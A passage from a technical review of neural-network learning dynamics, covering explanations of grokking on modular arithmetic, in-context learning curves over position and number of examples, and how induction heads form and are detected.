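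The two measures divide the run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorizes, so the training loss and the excluded loss both fall. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and held-out losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, which indicates that the cosine method is taking over. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network sheds what it had memorized, and the held-out loss drops only then. The cosine method is therefore in place well before the network generalizes, but the memorized part distorts the answers to unseen pairs until the end.

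These results count against one early explanation. The researcher Beren Millidge had suggested that after fitting the training data, a network wanders at random among parameter settings that fit equally well until it reaches one that generalizes. A random search would not show steady progress before the network generalizes. Boaz Barak and colleagues found further evidence against this explanation on a different task, in which a network has to tell whether certain bits of a string contain an odd or even number of ones. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, training several copies at once did not produce a success sooner, although it should have if the search were random.

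The phases depend more on theory than the gap does. Researchers can compute the two measures only after finding the frequencies in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when a network will generalize. *ExPLAIND* (2025) keeps memorization as the first phase, but says the network then builds a pipeline of internal representations and afterward aligns its input and output stages. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the selection of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial parameters give some frequencies a head start.

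The cosine method also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier work, changing the training settings produced different circuits (groups of components that together do one job) for the same task. One-layer fully connected networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers used far fewer. These findings limit what Nanda and colleagues' explanation covers, but they don't change the two accuracy curves.

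### Shrinking weights

Several explanations of the delay start from weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from merely fitting its training examples. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks took much longer to generalize with less weight decay and did not generalize without any regularization. They concluded that the cosine method solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, and that weight decay therefore gradually removes the memorized part.

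Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made this into a general theory about the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. They argue that a network can fit its training data at any norm above some value, but generalizes well only near a particular norm, *w*<sub>c</sub>. If training starts from a larger norm, *w*<sub>0</sub>, the network quickly finds a nearby way to fit the data. The training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay keeps changing the weights. With weight decay of strength γ, the norm takes about ln(*w*<sub>0</sub>/*w*<sub>c</sub>)/γ to reach *w*<sub>c</sub>, so halving the weight decay should double the delay before the network generalizes.

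For transformers trained on modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues also controlled the weight norm directly by starting from smaller weights and holding the norm constant during training. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together. This is better evidence that the norm affects when a network generalizes than seeing the norm fall as accuracy rises.

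But the simple formula cannot give the length of the delay in Nanda and colleagues' main run. With their settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a thousandth at each step, halving them in about 690 steps. Generalization came about 8,000 steps after memorization, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink the weights about 3,000-fold. Liu and colleagues' fuller version adds a slow period in which the gradient of the training loss mostly cancels the weight decay. The inverse proportion still holds, but the length of the delay then depends on details of the loss that the simple formula omits.

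*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) accounts for grokking by comparing two circuits, one that memorizes the training examples and one that generalizes. The memorizing circuit has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the generalizing circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. That is the generalizing circuit above some critical number of examples and the memorizing circuit below it.

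This account led to two new predictions. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalized should stop generalizing if researchers continue training it on a small enough part of the data. In "semi-grokking", a network trained close to the critical number should reach only middling held-out accuracy. Both effects appeared. On several tasks, held-out accuracy often fell to nearly zero during ungrokking, which would be hard to explain if generalizing were just the last stage of training.

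The measurements fit the efficiency explanation less well. One semi-grokking run reached about 70 percent held-out accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokking networks had the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the numbers of examples should be closer. The paper suggests that training sometimes finds a less efficient generalizing circuit before a better one, which is plausible but makes the critical number of examples harder to test.

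More recent theories try to derive the delay mathematically. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe a result by Musat that training quickly reaches zero training loss, and weight decay then moves the network among zero-loss solutions towards ones with a smaller norm. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a similar theory in which training has a fast and a slow timescale when regularization is weak. *To Grok Grokking* proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. *Reconciling grokking with statistical learning theory* (Oneto, Ridella and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing bounds on generalization, some of them based on norms, already help explain grokking.

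The proofs show that a delay can arise in this way even in very simple systems, but they cannot show that it does so in a transformer. They also all depend on a pressure towards small weights that is absent from some of the experiments.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues introduced grokking with a division example trained without weight decay. They used weight decay in most of their experiments but, according to an appendix, turned it off for this one to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Any theory in which grokking requires weight decay therefore conflicts with the first published case.

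Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight papers that find weight decay unnecessary for grokking and three that find it necessary. The count is rough, because one of the three, *Omnigrok*, includes an experiment on molecules that produced a delay without weight decay. The two groups also don't really conflict, since a network's failure to generalize without weight decay only shows what happens in one setting. A single sound example of grokking without weight decay is enough to refute the claim that grokking always needs it.

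In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) proposed an explanation that does not involve weight decay. They studied adaptive optimizers, which adjust the size of each parameter's update during training. Very late in training, the norm of the network's last layer repeatedly grew rapidly and then levelled off, and the loss spiked as the growth ended. They call each cycle a slingshot. Without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot. This could account for the division run, which used an adaptive optimizer, but it cannot be a general explanation. As Bertolotti and Cazzola note, slingshots disappear with weight decay, even though weight decay makes grokking more likely, and linear models can generalize late without slingshots.

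Tanishq Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a change from lazy to rich training. In lazy training the parameters stay so close to their initial values that the network behaves like a linear formula applied to fixed properties of the input. It can fit the training examples without learning the properties it needs to generalize. In rich training it learns new properties. Multiplying the network's outputs by a larger constant keeps it lazy for longer, and Kumar and colleagues used this to control the delay. They also observed grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained to minimize the squared difference between output and target.

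Bertolotti and Cazzola say that there is little evidence against this account, but elsewhere they say that two papers report findings inconsistent with it. They reasonably add that it gives little insight into how the network generalizes after it leaves the lazy phase. It also does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never left that phase without regularization.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found an unexpected explanation in the computer's arithmetic. A network normally turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores were 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for the other four. Softmax gives the right answer a probability of 75 percent, for a loss of 0.28. Doubling every score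 raises the probability to 97 percent and lowers the loss to 0.03 without changing the order of the candidates. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, without improving its method.

If the scores grow tenfold, the four wrong answers have a combined probability of about 6 in 100 billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 plus a number that small is rounded to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer no longer contributes to the updates. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their runs without weight decay, generalization stopped when the collapse began, and the collapse began later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit.

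They then replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A network trained without weight decay on 40 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 113 had stayed at chance accuracy on held-out pairs, but it grokked with the new function. Its weight norm rose substantially during the run, which is direct evidence that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. They also wrote an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights. With this optimizer, a transformer learning subtraction reached perfect held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

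Nanda and colleagues correctly reported that their networks did not generalize without regularization, but it would be a mistake to conclude that late generalization requires it. Running more seeds could not have exposed this mistake, because every run would have used the same arithmetic.

Softmax collapse explains why grokking often fails to occur without weight decay, and the growth of the scores explains much of the delay when it does occur. The collapse also explains why more training data can make weight decay unnecessary, since larger training sets are harder to fit and the collapse therefore comes later. But this mechanism cannot explain every reported case, because grokking has also been reported with squared error and in ridge regression, which involve no softmax. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains an important part of the delay, and they leave the suddenness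 of grokking for future work.

Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that no single mechanism explains grokking and that several may act at different stages. This is probably right, but it is compatible with almost any result unless someone specifies which mechanism operates when. The interventions are more informative than the general theories. Constraining the norm, rescaling the outputs and removing part of each update all change the delay, and any adequate explanation must account for all three effects.

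### What the changes left in place

The main finding from 2022 still holds. A small network trained in the usual way on part of a modular arithmetic table fits that part long before it gets the rest right. The delay usually shortens with more data, more weight decay or smaller initial weights. None of the explanations proposed since has led anyone to withdraw these findings, and researchers who explain the delay by softmax collapse have to account for the same curves as those who explain it by weight norms.

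Researchers have revised the known conditions for grokking. The delay on modular addition depends on the form of the input and the training methods, not on the task alone. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of the usual separate input for every number, training and held-out accuracy rose together. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking also becomes weaker as the task goes from adding two numbers to adding five.

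The delay isn't an artifact of how researchers detect it, even though they can remove it by changing the optimizer or the input format. They detect it by testing the network on held-out equations, and the test correctly shows that the network gets these wrong for a long time. The optimizer and the input format are part of what researchers are studying, so changing them changes the phenomenon itself, just as changing the pressure changes a melting point.

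The definition of grokking broadened along with the theories. Power and colleagues used the term for a rise in held-out accuracy from chance towards perfection, long after severe overfitting. Bertolotti and Cazzola require only a delay during which training loss is near zero and test performance is poor. Ridge regression has no chance level or perfect score, so grokking there means a late fall in prediction error. Liu and colleagues call one of their results grokking, though they acknowledge that generalization is only delayed and the improvement is not sharp. In another experiment, they counted a numerical prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01, and such a threshold can make gradual improvement look abrupt.

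The term "grokking" now covers two claims. The narrow claim is that networks trained on arithmetic tables can rise from chance to near-perfect test accuracy long after they fit the training data. The broad claim is that many learning systems can fit their training data well before they generalize. Researchers have good evidence for both, but the broad claim is much less surprising, because any system that reduces training error faster than test error will show some delay. Noam Levi and colleagues derived such a difference in speed for simple linear models. Their result helps explain the broad phenomenon, but it does not necessarily explain why a transformer learns division so late.

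### Images, molecules and language

The best evidence on how far grokking extends comes from Liu and colleagues, who set out to produce it in ordinary tasks. One task used MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Networks normally improve on its training and test images at about the same time. To get a clear delay between the two, Liu and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant greater than one. Grokking did not occur with the usual initial weights, and it weakened or disappeared with more images.

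They found weaker signs of grokking in two other tasks. With initial weights six times the usual size, a network that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only at around 1,000 steps. A network that predicted a property of molecules showed a sharp drop in test loss after about 10,000 steps when its initial weights were tripled. Neither network grokked with initial weights of the usual size.

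These experiments support the theory that led to them, since Liu and colleagues predicted which changes would create a delay. They are weak evidence that grokking is common in ordinary training, because producing it took unusual settings. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites reports of grokking in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, so grokking on images isn't confined to handwritten digits. Arithmetic tables still give the clearest cases. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a network with a poor internal representation of numbers does no better than chance on unseen sums, while even the raw pixels of a digit are enough to classify it fairly accurately.

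Some researchers had seen no clear signs of grokking in language models by 2022. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe a reasoning task that comes closer, in which Wang and colleagues trained transformers on basic facts, such as whom a person married and when the spouse was born, and on conclusions that combine two such facts. The networks learned to draw conclusions that were absent from the training data only after prolonged training. More data did not shorten the delay, although it did in most arithmetic experiments.

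*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines the circuit that researchers associate with this ability. High accuracy on unseen cases after long training and the formation of a particular reasoning path can occur separately, as they did with some mixtures of data. Even a mature circuit was of limited use for integrating new knowledge. Researchers who define grokking by the circuit would therefore disagree with those who define it by the accuracy curve about whether some of these networks had grokked. The curve is the safer definition because it stays the same when researchers revise their account of the circuit.

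Pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, is even harder to describe in these terms. A model usually reads most of the text only once or a few times, so there is no long period in which it keeps training on a fixed set it has already fitted. To look for grokking in pretraining, researchers have to redefine it. For instance, they might treat a group of texts as fitted once the loss on it levels off, and measure generalization by scores on a separate benchmark instead of held-out equations.

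A lag between those two measurements could be real and worth explaining, but it would differ from the phenomenon that Power and colleagues reported. Their held-out equations came from the same table as the training equations, and the network received no new training data during the delay. Benchmark tasks differ from the training text, and the model keeps training on new text. Its scores could rise late because the relevant material came late. To rule this out, researchers would have to stop adding new text and keep training the model on text it had already fitted. If the scores still rose, the result would be much closer to the original finding.

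## In-context learning curves, or how prediction improves with more input

Language models improve as they receive more input, even while their parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they measure it either by how much a model's loss falls from the start of a text to later positions, or by how its accuracy on a task changes as someone adds worked examples to the prompt. Both measurements can be plotted against the amount of input, but the evidence that the curve keeps its shape is much better for loss than for accuracy.

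### Loss against position in a text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports the loss at each position in 1,024-token sequences for transformers trained on web pages. For a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in position multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The loss fell more steeply for larger models. LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, matched transformers on early tokens but not on later ones.

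The paper suggests that the power law might come from long-range correlations in language or from some general feature of the architecture and its training, but it doesn't choose between them. It also lists as a caveat that none of its scaling laws had a solid theoretical explanation.

Later work suggests that the text determines much of the curve's shape. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of transformer on short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The early part of the curve fell as about *n*<sup>−0.325</sup>, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens, with a similar exponent for all three. On Wikipedia articles the exponent was −0.265. These models were all transformers, though, and the LSTM result shows that architecture can matter at later positions.

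Cagnetta and colleagues also explain where the curve flattens. A model can learn to use a token *n* places back only if the correlation over that distance is detectable in its training data. Correlations weaken with distance as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, and the sampling noise in *P* training tokens shrinks as *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so the usable distance grows as *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. If β were 1, a hundred times as much data would let the model use text ten times as far back. The theory predicts that the loss curves for different distances fall onto a single curve after rescaling, and they approximately did in the experiments.

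Treating a falling curve as evidence that the model uses context means assuming that later tokens are not easier to predict for some other reason. They might be easier if, for instance, documents tend to open with names and end with standard phrases. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes a dataset that deals with this by randomly rotating each sequence, so that tokens at every position are about equally hard to predict from the same amount of context. If the loss is then lower at position 100 than at position 90, the ten extra tokens of context must have helped.

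A flat curve may mean that distant tokens are useless or that the model cannot use them. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) finds that most next-token predictions need only nearby text, even in government reports and book chapters. An average over all tokens can therefore hide a model's failure to use distant text in the few cases where it matters.

Two models can have nearly equal losses late in an input but differ greatly in their ability to retrieve a detail from it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, measured loss by position in models with 3 billion parameters, on books, in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. One model was a transformer with full attention, which can look back at every earlier token. Another could look back only 8,000 tokens but kept training some of its parameters on the text as it read. The second model had a lower loss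 at every position, though the difference was small near the end. When a passkey was hidden in 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model retrieved it 99 percent of the time and the other model 6 percent.

The curve also depends on the length of text used in training. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, using full attention and the other methods. For every method, the 128,000-token curve looked more like a stretched version of the 32,000-token curve than a continuation of it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that modestly sized models trained on eight-token inputs predicted very early tokens better than its largest models trained on 1,024-token inputs. A claim about a position curve therefore has to specify the model, the kind of text and the training length.

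### Accuracy against the number of examples

The other curve became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They gave each model a question preceded by no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. In one task, the models had to remove random symbols from a word, and accuracy rose with the number of examples, more steeply in larger models.

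On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. The first example raised the score more than all the others combined. Brown and colleagues say the general trend held for most of their tasks, although GPT-3 still struggled on some, including some reading comprehension tests. They called their plots of performance against number of examples "in-context learning curves". They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

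Models that accept longer inputs allowed researchers to extend the curve. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of possible labels. It concluded that the gains didn't come from processing the examples together. Short prompts worked very well when they included only the examples most similar to the question, so long prompts may help partly because they are more likely to contain a close match. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found improvement in classification and summarization but no clear trend in translation or reasoning.

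Results from 2025 and 2026 vary even more:

- According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), GPT-4.1 did better with many examples than with few on eight tasks from a collection of hard reasoning problems, but not on standard academic benchmarks.
- In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7 percent and o3-mini by about 1.8 percent, and o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. The paper promotes its own model, which gained over 15 percent, so its choice of tasks may not be neutral.
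- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose, peaked and declined in every model tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples.
- *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 models on plots used to calibrate quantum computers. With five examples instead of none, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44.4 to 84.7. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and then got worse, and the decline was steeper in the largest.

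Some models are less accurate with examples than without them. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found this in several open models that classified small photographs. Their accuracy had not recovered after 64 examples, and model size did not predict which models would fail. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), extra examples helped at first, but as the prompt grew longer, accuracy fell below its level with no examples.

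To measure an in-context learning curve, researchers have to keep the questions fixed and change only the number of examples. Not every report of trouble with long inputs meets this condition. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from their input. All models did worse on longer contexts, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved only 16.2 percent of tasks with 32,000 tokens or more. But those tasks also contain more material to learn, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding examples.

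The accuracy curve therefore has no typical shape and is not a single phenomenon. Brown and colleagues' finding still holds for the models and tasks they tested, but more examples do not always improve accuracy.

### A single score for the position curve

Researchers often reduce the position curve to one number. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced the in-context learning score, defined as the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model predicts later tokens better relative to earlier ones. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the same positions and averages over 100,000 rows of text.

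Suppose that a model's loss at position *n* is

*L*(*n*) = 2 + 2*n*<sup>−0.3</sup>.

The exponent is close to those that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, and the other numbers are invented for the example.

| Position *n* | 2*n*<sup>−0.3</sup> | Loss *L*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.234 | 3.234 |
| 50 | 0.619 | 2.619 |
| 500 | 0.310 | 2.310 |

The score is 2.310 − 2.619, or about −0.31. Loss is a negative logarithm, so the model typically gives the actual token about 1.36 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

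Now suppose that another model's loss is 0.5 lower at every position. It is a much better model, giving actual tokens about 1.65 times as much probability, but its losses of 1.810 and 2.119 produce the same score of −0.31. The score also depends on which positions are compared. For the first model, positions 5 and 50 give 2.619 − 3.234, or about −0.62, which is twice the original score even though the later position is again ten times the earlier one.

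A model's score can also improve because its early predictions get worse. If its loss rises by 0.1 at position 50 and stays the same at position 500, its score goes from −0.31 to −0.41. Something similar happened in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which compared an ordinary 36-layer transformer with a "looped" one. The looped model passes its input through some of its layers twice and so has only 28 distinct layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained both models on the same 100 billion tokens. To reduce noise, they averaged the losses over positions 40 to 60 and, separately, over positions 490 to 510.

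The looped model's loss fell more between the two ranges, but it started higher and was still above the ordinary model's at the end of the text. Its better score therefore doesn't mean that it predicted late tokens better. Still, its larger improvement wasn't merely a quirk of the calculation, because on school mathematics problems it was more accurate than the ordinary model at every number of examples tested, though only barely with eight.

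In other models, the score and task accuracy are barely related. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model without counting its loss on tokens that it could predict by copying an earlier repetition. Its score got worse over training, while an ordinary model's score improved abruptly. They then gave both models five examples of each of 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one from the prompt. The models' accuracies were similar, at 19.5 and 20.6 percent. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's abrupt improvement disappeared. The main results, which come from one run of each kind, suggest that the usual score mostly measures how well a model predicts repeated text, for which induction heads are the proposed mechanism.

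The phenomenon is the position curve, of which the score is one summary. Two models with the same score may have very different curves, and a sudden change in the score may come from a few kinds of token. Plotting the whole curve at several stages of training avoids most of these mistakes. Even reporting the two losses separately would have shown why the looped model's score was better.

### Inference, gradient descent and mixtures of strategies

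*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes that a model uses its input to infer a hidden "concept", such as the topic or task that the examples share. Bayesian inference means updating the probability of each possibility according to how well it fits the evidence. Suppose the odds start at nine to one against the right task, and each example fits that task three times as well as it fits the only alternative. The probability of the right task then rises from 10 percent with no examples to 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96 percent after one to five examples. If models work this way, accuracy should rise quickly while the task is uncertain and level off once it is clear.

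The theory also implies that longer examples should help, because they give more evidence about the concept. In a test with GPT-3, five long examples raised accuracy by almost one percentage point over five short ones, about 56 percent of the benefit of having ten short examples. The result is consistent with the theory, but the effect is small, and a benefit from extra relevant text would be consistent with most explanations.

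The rival proposal is that the network runs a learning algorithm internally. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied networks trained to infer a linear rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a network should predict 6 for the input 3. Gradient descent can fit the rule *y* = *wx* by starting with *w* = 0 and repeatedly adding the average of *x*(*y* − *wx*) over the pairs, multiplied by a step size, to *w*. The average is initially (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so with a step size of 0.2, *w* becomes 1 and the prediction is 3. Two more steps raise *w* to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction to 4.5 and then 5.25.

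A simplified attention layer can carry out the first step without changing any parameters. It multiplies each example's output by the product of its input and the query, which gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. It then averages these to get 15 and multiplies by 0.2 to get 3, the same prediction. Additional layers can take further steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks of this simplified kind behaved much like gradient descent. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) found that the best-matching algorithm shifted from gradient descent towards exact statistical solutions as networks got deeper.

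For linear rules, the curve can help show which algorithm a network uses. If the data contain no noise and the rule has eight unknown coefficients, an exact method can usually find the rule from eight examples, so its error should drop to zero at that point. A few steps of gradient descent would still leave some error there, and the error would fall more gradually. The curve is less useful for distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian inference, because the two can make the same predictions. When the coefficients and noise are normally distributed, the best Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, which gradient descent can also compute if it runs for long enough with a suitable penalty. Both theories can therefore be true of the same network, with Bayesian inference describing what it computes and gradient descent describing how.

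Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence comes from networks with hand-built parameters or training designed for this kind of task. They argue that the required conditions don't hold in models trained on ordinary text. They also found that a real language model responded differently to worked examples in its prompt than to gradient descent on the same examples, for instance in how much the order of the examples mattered. This is a good objection to extending the theory to language models, but it doesn't undermine the results on linear rules.

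On ordinary text, the position curve can't show whether a transformer learns from its context by gradient descent, because a network that does use gradient descent can produce nearly the same curve. In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a transformer, leaving it no memory beyond the current token, and updated its parameters by gradient descent after each token. When training had prepared the network for these updates, its loss over 128 tokens was almost as low as that of a transformer with full attention.

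Neither theory in its simple form explains why accuracy sometimes falls as examples are added. An ideal Bayesian with the right assumptions would not, on average, do worse with more genuine examples, and neither would a well-tuned learning algorithm. Defenders can reply that real models only approximate these methods and do so badly in long prompts. That is plausible, but then an account of the approximation errors would have to explain most of the decline.

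Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that a network's behaviour is a mixture of two strategies whose weights change during training. One is to assume that the current task was seen in training and work out which it is. The other is to use a general method suited to the whole family of tasks. Suppose the training tasks were multiplying by 1 and by 3, and the new task is multiplying by 2.2. The first strategy will settle on 3, and its error will stop falling however many examples it gets. The general strategy will keep approaching 2.2. The experimenter can tell the two error curves apart here only because they know which tasks were in the training data. For a language model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any task is new.

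### Random labels, training variety and fading

A rising accuracy curve does not show that a model learned the rule in the examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy fell only slightly and usually stayed well above its level without examples. The examples apparently helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format of the answer. This fits the idea that models recognize tasks they already know. It is harder to explain if the model runs gradient descent on the labels, because random labels contain no rule to find.

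Later studies limited the claim. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo et al., 2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied greatly with the task and the setup. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, for example by marking favourable reviews as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, while large ones increasingly followed the reversed labels. Large models can therefore take a rule from the examples even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Part of the original finding still holds. Correct labels often contribute less than the rise in accuracy suggests, so a fair test needs a comparison with random labels.

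In some of the tasks Şahin and colleagues used, the right answer often appeared among the examples by chance, as the answer to a different question. When they controlled for this by choosing examples with other answers, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 20.6 to 15.1 percent, so more than a quarter of its apparent success had depended on having the answer in the prompt.

Whether a network can handle a new task also depends on how many different tasks it trained on. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on varying numbers of linear rules. With few rules, the networks behaved like a Bayesian who assumes that every task comes from the training list, and they did poorly on new rules. Above a threshold number of rules, their predictions came close to those of ridge regression,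 and they did well on new rules. The paper calls the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network ignores the actual list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues describe this kind of transition as a rational choice between two Bayesian strategies, one of which is simpler to represent. The two groups disagree about whether to call the behaviour Bayesian, but both treat the transition as the fact to explain.

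In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers first learned to classify images from examples in their input, then gradually stopped doing so, even as their training loss kept falling. Kapl and colleagues reproduced this with handwritten characters, using inputs that each contained eight labelled images and a query. Every character in the training set had a fixed label, so a network could classify the query either from the examples or from a memorized label.

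They tested the use of examples with new characters, reassigning the labels in every input, and tested memory with familiar characters that did not appear among the eight examples. Accuracy on the first test rose early and then slowly declined as accuracy on the second improved. When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels throughout training, so that memory was useless, all four kinds of network they tried reached almost 100 percent on the task and had not lost the ability after a million steps. The decline therefore seems to come from competition with memory, not from long training alone.

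*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained very small language models, with at most 7.5 million parameters, on tasks with a fixed rule and varied the number of examples in each training input. On tasks such as manipulating strings, more examples made the models rely more on them, and accuracy fell towards chance when the examples conflicted with the rule. On arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference.

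All of these networks were small and their tasks artificial, so the results don't show that large language models lose in-context learning as training continues. But they mean that a test at the end of training can miss an ability the network had earlier. Grokking carries the opposite risk, because the network may develop the ability only after the test.

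## Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences

The usual in-context learning score mostly reflects how well a model predicts repeated text, and researchers have traced much of that ability to induction heads. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described these attention heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Suppose a model has read A B C A B and has to predict the next token. For each token, an attention head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. A weight is large when a "query" computed from the current token matches a "key" computed from the other token. Predicting C takes two heads in different layers:

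1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, and marks the token with its predecessor. The B in position 2 now carries the mark "after A", and the C in position 3 carries the mark "after B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the B in position 5, with all the marks. Only the C in position 3 carries the mark "after B", so the head gives it most of the weight.
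3. The induction head copies the identity of that token towards the output, which raises the probability of C.

The induction head attends to the C rather than the earlier B. It relies on the mark at position 3, which records the token before the C. An earlier attention layer has to write that mark, so a single layer isn't enough. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

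### The induction score

To detect induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of *s* random tokens twice, leaving off the last token of the repetition, and record where each head attends. Şahin and colleagues use the score

(1/(*s* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*s* + *i*, *i* + 1), summed over *i* from 1 to *s* − 1,

where *A*(*p*, *q*) is the weight that the head gives position *q* when the current token is at position *p*. The token at position *s* + *i* first occurred at position *i*, so position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed it. The score is therefore the average attention from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence.

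In the sequence A B C A B, *s* is 3. If a head gives the first B an attention weight of 0.9 at the second A, and gives C a weight of 0.7 at the second B, its score is the average, 0.8. On a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03.

The tokens have to be random because a head reading ordinary text might attend to the right word merely for fitting there often. But the score measures only attention, and an induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore measures copying separately. In its models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its probability. Studies that select heads by attention alone may include some of these heads.

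### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied 34 transformers, each trained once, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Most had one to six layers. About half of these small models were attention-only, meaning they lacked MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the components that process each token's list of numbers separately. Six larger models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

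Every model with more than one layer went through the same transition early in training. Before it, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 lower than at token 50, and afterwards it was about 0.4 lower. Induction heads formed in the same window. The main text gives this window as roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although the description of the small models gives theirs as about 1 to 3 billion. The training loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and never improved much at using context.

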